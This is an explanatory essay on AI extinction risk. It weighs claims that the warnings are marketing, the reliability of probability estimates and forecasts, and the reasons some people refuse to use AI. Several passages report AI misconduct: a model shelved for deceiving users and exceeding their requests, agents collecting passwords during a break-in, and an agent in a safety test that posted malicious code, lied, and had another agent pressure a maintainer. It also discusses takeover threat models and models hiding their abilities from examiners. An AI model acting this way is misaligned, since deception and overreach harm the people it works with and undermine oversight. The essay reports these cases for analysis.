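A company might exaggerate the danger on purpose, or its staff might sincerely give warnings that happen to bring in money. Marcus leans toward the second explanation. He writes that venture capitalists put in billions more whenever doomers "scream that AI is going to kill us all", but he thinks people in at least some of the companies really believe it. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded", which is hard to reconcile with the theory that Amodei is running a clever campaign.

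The events of September 2026 are a fair test of the claim that the industry deliberately exaggerates the risk of extinction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race between companies, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

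Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and his finances give him some credibility. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI and could profit if fear raised its value, but attacking a company in public is an odd way to raise its price. Coxon also wrote that executives tone down their fears when they speak to the press, which is the opposite of what a marketing campaign would do.

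Evan Hubinger's reply is even harder to explain as marketing. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company and was about to offer shares to the public, so no marketing department would have chosen that message.

Coxon and Hubinger can be sincere and still be wrong. Their posts are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but weaker evidence of what will happen. Marcus doubts that people at these companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

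Anthropic's share sale is weak evidence on whether talk of extinction serves the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same list of risks included Amodei's reputation, which was unlikely to attract investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The warning may have impressed them, but they may equally have ignored it and looked at the revenue.

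The companies' advertising is more revealing, because no law requires it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video in which the model formats a legal contract, builds a 3D game and books a tennis court. OpenAI was boasting of the model's power when it used the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI as versatile as a person), but it was selling the model as useful rather than frightening.

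Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it was too deceptive and went beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). If safety were only a sales pitch, we would expect OpenAI to announce the danger and then sell the model. It also confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, which doesn't look like a publicity stunt. But customers don't want a deceptive assistant either, so a company with no fear of extinction might have done the same. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

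After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already paused much of its model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Critics can fairly call a company reckless if it warns of extinction and keeps developing AI, but that charge makes sense only if the warnings are sincere or true.

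So the theory of deliberate exaggeration predicts few of these events. They don't refute Marcus's claim about the effect of sincere warnings, but he offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, was dismissing such warnings as speculative.

### Who gains from regulation

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the theory to the economist George Stigler and argues that AI is especially prone to capture, because it changes quickly and a few rich companies know far more about it than regulators do. Fear of extinction could help those companies by justifying rules that only they can afford to follow.

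California, New York and Illinois now have similar rules for the most advanced AI models. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the startup lobbying group Engine says these rules may suit the largest developers while burdening startups that build on their models. Engine represents those startups, so it has an interest in this argument. But the rules' direct duties fall on the largest developers, and OpenAI opposed the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

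The warnings have also had results the companies can't have wanted. Sanders used the leaders' admissions of danger to argue for his bill to halt their work. If the companies hoped the warnings would bring friendly regulation, the plan has gone badly so far.

Critics also disagree about what the companies want. Some say that talk of extinction wins them rules that shut out rivals, while the *Nature* editorial held that it weakens calls for regulation. Both could be true in different places, but if both new rules and the absence of rules count as success for the companies, the theory is very hard to test. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan calls the companies' requests for regulation "theater". He thinks they want credit for asking while keeping control of the answer. He also predicts that,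 once they are publicly traded, they will excuse missed targets by telling investors they were busy saving humanity. Anthropic's quarterly reports will soon make it possible to check that prediction.

Industry influence is real, whatever one thinks of these motives. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports in the United States, found that companies had disproportionate influence in the committees that produced them, and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that priorities set largely by companies leave out addiction and the loss of skills. In both cases, companies could shape the agenda just by taking part, without appealing to fear of extinction. If anything, that fear works against the assumption that AI must spread.

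### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the argument about ideology in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements whose members hope to use technology to surpass human biology, create superintelligence or spread through space. Rationalism here means an online community, formed largely around Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

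Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, the same vision of utopia drives people to build AI as a way to reach it and to fear that AI could prevent it. They want engineers to build systems for specific tasks, which people can test properly, rather than a machine that is supposed to do everything.

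Forlini notes that Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario denies being an effective altruist. These social ties help explain who worried about AI early and who paid for the research, but much less about why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the same fear after decades of mainstream work on neural networks.

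People also don't need to accept longtermism to care about extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, even if future generations count for nothing. If that probability is about right, a reader can reject every movement in the acronym and still think the risk is worth preventing.

A claim can have objectionable origins and still be true. The Nazi government campaigned against smoking partly out of concern for racial health, but smoking does cause lung cancer, and German researchers of the time were among the first to link the two. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, add that the critics have a worldview too. They compared manifestos by people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and scholars who stress present harms, and found that each group's picture of society can narrow the policies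 it is willing to consider.

### Jordan on young people and research

Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, has a broader complaint about talk of superintelligence. He doesn't mind it as science fiction, but he told *Libération* in late September 2026 that its dominance in discussions of AI is "very, very harmful" to technology, young people and the outlook of whole countries.

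Jordan is scornful of young employees who resign in public. He calls them naive, says many are not really engineers, and claims they pretend to give up money when they already have their stock options. This description fits Coxon poorly, because his job was technical and he gave up his Anthropic shares. Jordan's remark about stock options does apply to the OpenAI shares Coxon kept.

There is some evidence that the fear hurts people. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at the UK AI Security Institute and three leading AI companies had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. These people work in the field, though, and Jordan offers no data on young people in general. A warning can also be distressing and correct, like an accurate diagnosis of a serious illness. The distress is still a good reason to avoid stating guesses as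 facts, particularly to teenagers deciding what to study.

Jordan wants researchers to treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon and to build products that work for real people. He blames the July break-in on bad engineering, encouraged by science-fiction dreams, and says that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. Chemical engineers do set off explosions to study them, inside vessels built to withstand the blast, so his comparison strongly supports better containment but gives little reason to stop testing what dangerous systems do. If he means that the fear of superintelligence is taking resources from better research, then like other critics who call it a distraction, he needs evidence, such as grants or students moving from one field to the other.

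## The argument that estimates of catastrophe are too unreliable to act on

The case for dismissing extinction as a distraction and the case for pausing AI both depend on how large the risk is, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can tell. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that the published estimates are guesses and that governments shouldn't restrict AI because of them.

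### Three ways to support a probability

A car insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because it has records of similar drivers. There are no such records for extinction by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

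A good theory can make it possible to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, such as human extinction from an asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Asteroids follow known physics, but the danger from AI depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do, and nobody has a tested theory of those.

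The remaining evidence is the forecaster's own record, but predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

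A test of forecasters could expose a habit of exaggeration much better by asking only about rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. Such a test still wouldn't show that skill at forecasting earthquakes carries over to AI, so it wouldn't answer the main objection.

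Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has the burden of proof. This political principle gives no reason to think the true risk is lower. It can also place the burden of proof on a company that builds a dangerous system, since the company imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

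### What forecasters and researchers have said

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get better estimates. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. A quarter of the AI specialists said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Koçak and colleagues note that a separate effort to bring opposing experts together also took months and produced little agreement.

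Surveys of AI researchers give somewhat higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and researchers randomly received one of three versions. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for a version about people being unable to control AI.

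Those answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. The survey's forecasts of progress had a similar problem. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. These inconsistencies are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such numbers are unreliable.

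Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics have also objected to the survey's vague scenarios and its funding. Another common complaint is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which organized the survey, answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed worriers probably did not produce the result. But their agreement with everyone else may also mean that 5% is just what researchers write when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

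For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate probabilities. They analyzed surveys from 4,260 people. Only 3% of answers named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control, while 11% named malicious use. These results are compatible with the earlier survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

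The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Narayanan co-wrote its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). This is consistent with his 2024 essay, in which he and Kapoor objected to forecasts of extinction but thought forecasts of AI milestones could be useful. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

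*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, reports much higher estimates. The experts thought that without new precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that such risks would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

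| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% or 10% (medians), depending on wording |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
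| Risk experts, 2025 | AI causes, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Anyone who quotes "10%" from the bottom rows as the experts' chance of extinction has misread the question.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming recent estimates. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in Toronto in November 2026 he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means AI systems with their own goals running the world as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military, according to a comparison quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).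 Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than predicting extinction.

A week later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be higher if companies raced ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he was speaking as a private citizen and pointed to the recent mathematical results and METR's findings at Anthropic. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down.

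This is still a guess by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Christiano knows the technology very well, but he has no past takeovers to count and no record of predicting them. Breaking the guess into parts does help. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his two figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover about 30% of the time. Unless companies slow down, everyone will know by November 2027 whether superintelligence has arrived. The 30% is much harder to check, and most of the disagreement about whether people could keep control is over that figure.

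### How the forecasts have scored

The tournament's organizers have since scored 38 of its 172 questions, all short-term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
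| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The specialists' success on the AI questions therefore doesn't show that they were also right about extinction. They did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps the specialists expected all technology to advance faster, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. There were also only four AI questions, and one surprise about language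 models could have upset the forecasts on all of them.

The scores do matter to anyone whose low estimate of extinction depends on slow progress. Using the 2026 panel's medians, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk of the catastrophe the panel considered at roughly 2.8% by 2100 (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%). If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the risk would be roughly 6%. A skeptic who expects people to keep control of very capable AI has much less reason to revise their estimate.

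Confident alarmists have also been wrong, but by overestimating progress. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad medal scores 0.95. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. If he was 95% confident in the thirty-year prediction, it scores 0.90. Elon Musk said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. If he was 80% confident, his prediction scores 0.64.

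The two misses show that knowing and fearing a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will arrive, which is a reason to be careful with Christiano's three years. They don't show that the danger is imaginary, and Vinge was closer than most people in 1993 would have been.

Forecasts of extinction itself can't have a fair record, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Every past prediction of extinction that anyone can check has failed, and this would be true whether or not the danger was real. Bets on extinction have a similar problem, because the winner couldn't collect. In a 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan therefore paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

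### Whether evidence could prove the forecast wrong

If no evidence could count against a prediction of extinction, people have little reason to believe it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose theory, they argue, makes predictions about future superintelligences but none that anyone can test on the systems that come before them. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the answer, since they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they open by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their demand for testable predictions is fair nonetheless.

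Some steps of the extinction argument can be tested now. If the argument is right about unintended aims and instrumental convergence, weaker versions of both should appear in today's models. The agents that collected passwords during the July break-in fit that prediction. Field reports another case that Christiano described, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site during a British government safety test. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied and had a second agent pose as a user to pressure the maintainer. If capable agents had reliably stopped at such obstacles, that would have counted against the theory.

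These cases favor Yudkowsky and Soares over people who thought AI would never behave this way, but not over optimists who expected bad behavior and think engineers will fix it in time, because those optimists predicted the same events. The optimists' theory is equally hard to refute before a superintelligence exists. To test the two theories against each other, both sides would have to write down in advance what they expect as models improve, such as whether deception will become rarer or only harder to detect.

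Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a slow way to test estimates of its risk. Suppose one person puts the risk of takeover at 10% a year and another at 0.1%. A year without a takeover favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1, and it would take about 22 such years to favor it by ten to one. An estimate of 99% within three years can be refuted much sooner.

### Eighty million expected deaths

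A low estimate can still be a reason to act. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people equals

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate comes to about 30 million expected deaths, or roughly 390,000 a year from 2022 to 2100. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and few people would say that is too few to act on. So a skeptic who accepts the superforecasters' estimate still needs another reason for doing nothing.

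However, expected deaths measure what is at stake, while a policy's value depends on how much of that risk it removes and how much harm and expense it causes. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million expected lives, but a policy that mistakenly raised it to 1.1% would lose as many. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger.

Their deeper objection is that people can justify almost anything with invented numbers if the stakes are high enough. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some arguments about extinction work similarly, by counting everyone who might ever be born. If 10¹⁶ future people are at stake, an action that reduced the risk by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives, compared with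 eight if only people alive today are counted. Nobody could show that the one-in-a-billion figure was wrong.

So tiny probabilities dominate the calculation mainly when the stakes have no limit. A 0.38% or 5% risk to living people is not the tiny chance that Pascal's argument depends on, and people buy insurance against smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has shown the risk isn't one in a million, which would mean 8,000 expected deaths. The risk could be that low, but uncertainty doesn't justify using the lowest figure. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million, and gives the other 10% to a risk of 1%, should act on an average of about 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% estimate, even though that estimate is probably wrong. Critics can reasonably object that the 10% is invented too, and the calculation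 doesn't resolve that objection.

Low estimates may also assume that people will take precautions, a problem skeptics rarely mention. Some members of the 2026 panel doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to force governments to act. A forecast that is low for this reason is not evidence that precautions are unnecessary. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what people want is part of making a product that sells.

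### Choosing policies without agreeing on a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, we can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, so the chosen policies should also do well if the risk is high. AI Impacts makes the related point that rushing a technology and regulating it both rest on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down.

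A break-even calculation shows which policies depend on the disagreement. Suppose better security for AI models does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 lives and removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction. It is worthwhile if that risk is above 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Suppose a long halt to AI delays new medicines and other benefits worth 50 million lives but removes half of the risk. It is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.25%. On these invented figures, the superforecasters and the AI researchers should both accept the security measure, but only the researchers' 5% would justify the halt. If the risk is really one in a million, the security measure would need other benefits to justify it, such as keeping criminals from stealing powerful hacking tools.

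Security is a good candidate because people with very different fears want it. Christiano said in an interview that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He worries that if a company slowed down for safety, a rival country could steal its models and race ahead. He also wants the companies to stop improving their training methods until they fix this, which could take six to twelve months. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero would accept better security but reject the pause.

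Measures that everyone can accept tend to be modest, and modest measures are unlikely to be enough if Christiano's 10% estimate for the coming year is about right. Governments can partly address this by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger stricter rules, such as agents escaping from a well-secured test or a model hiding its abilities from its examiners. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. People who disagree about the probability could still agree on these triggers, but the triggers would help only if the warning came early enough to act on.

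## The case for refusing to use AI

People who refuse to use AI mostly object to how companies make it, what it does to its users, or how it reached them. Those objections would remain even if AI posed no risk of extinction. So a teacher deciding whether to allow chatbots in class, or an illustrator thinking of trying an image generator, doesn't need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, though a government deciding whether to halt AI does.

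*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research, nearly all in the United States. Of those who did not regularly use AI for programming, 210 explained why, and some gave several reasons. Forty-five feared that relying on AI would stop them from becoming competent programmers. The same number had ethical objections, chiefly to AI's environmental damage and the conduct of AI companies. Forty-two said they didn't need AI, 41 said it didn't save time, and 40 complained about its mistakes.

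The respondents were volunteers, so the counts are weak evidence about scientists in general, and someone who has no need for AI isn't refusing it. Still, a better model would address the complaints about mistakes and wasted time but not the ethical objections, and it might make the worry about competence worse.

### Complicity in how companies make AI

The argument from complicity has three premises:

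1. Companies wrong people when they make AI, by copying work without permission, underpaying workers or damaging the environment.
2. Someone who uses AI takes part in that wrong or profits from it.
3. People shouldn't do that without a good enough reason.

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Eight had never used generative AI. One artist interviewed compared training on scraped art to tracing. Fan artists condemn tracing another person's drawing but accept drawing over a template published for that purpose, because its maker agreed. Another artist had stopped posting work online. A third felt guilty for once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal". The researchers had invited artists with any opinion of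 AI, but mostly critics came forward, so the interviews are better evidence of why some artists refuse AI than of how many do.

Nobody seriously disputes that companies copied the work, but whether the copying was legal is still contested. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Artists complain that nobody asked them, and a ruling that training is lawful doesn't address that complaint. On labor, *Time* reported in 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text to help train ChatGPT to avoid it.

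The second premise is harder to defend, because the copying happened before the user typed anything. A refuser can reply that companies will keep copying for as long as it pays, but then refusing is worthwhile only if enough people join in. Another reply is that it is wrong to profit from a theft even when declining would not undo it, as with buying a bicycle you know is stolen. Many of the artists took this second view and described staying away from AI as solidarity with other artists.

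The third premise allows exceptions. Phones and clothes also come from badly paid work, and few people give up all of them. Refusing AI while keeping a phone isn't hypocritical if AI is easier to do without, but that defense gets weaker as AI becomes more useful.

If the wrong is copying work without consent, a model trained only on work whose creators agreed would avoid it. One artist said that such a model would feel "a lot more ethical", though she still worried that people would use it to make degrading pictures. An article from the American Association of University Professors extends the objection to colleges, which hope to prevent cheating by steering students toward AI tutoring. It argues that generative AI is fundamentally incompatible with academic integrity, partly because of how companies got their training data.

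### Electricity

Environmental damage was the most common ethical worry among O'Brien's scientists. One wrote that the damage wasn't worth "the small amount of time they would save me". For ordinary chatbot questions, the damage is small too. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text question to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the average ChatGPT question at 0.34. At Altman's figure, someone who asks 20 questions a day uses

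20 × 0.34 × 365 ≈ 2,500 watt-hours a year

which is about as much as an average American home uses in two hours. Boiling a liter of water takes as much electricity as roughly 300 questions.

Both figures come from companies that benefit from reporting low numbers, and neither includes training the models. They also don't apply to agents, which may work for hours on a single request. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. If 2% of that paid for electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the researcher would use 480 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 16 American homes. The 2% is a guess, but even if the share were much lower, a heavy user of agents would use far more electricity than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

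The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. In mid-2025 ChatGPT received around 2.5 billion questions a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that comes to 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what data centers used in 2024. Most of their electricity therefore goes to training, heavier uses of AI, and computing unrelated to chatbots. Giving up a chatbot saves almost no energy. People who oppose a data center in their own town have a better environmental case, because one site can strain the local grid or water supply.

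### Loss of skill and judgment

People who hand a task to AI practice it less, so they lose the skill or never acquire it. That is a reason to refuse AI if they will still need the skill, either to catch the AI's mistakes or to manage without it. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Olivia Guest makes this argument about students. She says students who learn through automation won't be able to solve problems "when something actually breaks".

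The most widely cited evidence that experts lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers began using AI in some examinations to mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

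The drop is unlikely to be chance, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the centers examined 1,382 people in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is below the earlier rate. AI normally helps, and a 2024 analysis that pooled 44 randomized trials found a detection rate of 44.7% with it and 36.7% without. Either very experienced doctors lost so much skill in three months of using AI that the AI itself couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed too. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to work with AI for some months and then taking it away.

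Even if the whole drop were loss of skill, that wouldn't mean hospitals should refuse the AI. AI raised detection by about 22% relative to working without it in the pooled trials, while exposure to AI lowered unaided detection by about 21% in Poland. If both effects held in the same hospital, its doctors would find more adenomas overall as long as they had AI for at least half of their examinations. Patients would be worse off in hospitals where the AI was often missing or broken.

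Researchers have run experiments on students, and the results depend on the design of the tool. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI, and they didn't realize that the chatbot had hurt them. Other students used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints based on teachers' advice. Compared with the students who had only books and notes, they did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam.

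*Refusing Educational Technology*, by Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, cites this experiment as a warning that AI can harm learning, though only half of the experiment supports that. It also cites a 2026 review that found no consistent evidence of benefit in schools. But AI has clearly helped in some trials. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students take one lesson in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor that guided them step by step. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, judging by tests taken right after each lesson. In Nigeria, a World Bank team randomly offered secondary students a six-week after-school program in which teachers guided them through work with a chatbot. The students' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 62nd percentile. The comparison group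 had no after-school program, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching.

Adults learning on the job can have the same problem as the Turkish students. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without it. O'Brien and colleagues quote the study's finding that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code.

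There is good evidence against letting beginners use chatbots that give them answers, but little against AI that makes them do the work themselves. This distinction is of limited use to teachers, because even if a school chooses an AI tutor that makes students do the work, they can still get answers from chatbots on their phones. The experiments also lasted weeks at most, and nobody knows how ten years of schooling with AI affects students.

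### What a university is for

An undergraduate essay on the causes of the First World War is worth writing only because of what the student learns from it, so a better essay produced by a machine has no value. The *Open Letter* (2025) that Guest, Iris van Rooij and other academics sent to Dutch universities says the aim of academic training is to learn to deal with new problems, not to solve problems "as efficiently and quickly as possible". It asks universities to ban AI from student assignments as they ban essay mills, companies that write students' essays for a fee.

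The philosopher Megan Fritts, quoted in Daily Nous' *Should Humanities Faculty Aim to Ban AI from Their Classrooms?* (2025), makes a similar case for the humanities. She accepts that students will use AI everywhere else, so she wants the classroom to have different norms, with people shunning tools that take over "the task of genuine expression". *Bullshit Universities* describes a possible alternative. Software already summarizes the readings and writes the assignments, other software can grade them, and photorealistic "digital humans" may soon give the lectures.

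Downes and Mines, in *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, extend the argument beyond universities. They think effort is valuable in three ways. It develops people's abilities, it shows others that we care (a condolence note written by a chatbot loses something, however eloquent), and it has moral standing in societies that admire hard work. The third is weaker than the others, because the fact that people admire hard work doesn't show that they are right to. Downes and Mines don't apply this argument to every task, and would happily automate some, such as washing the dishes.

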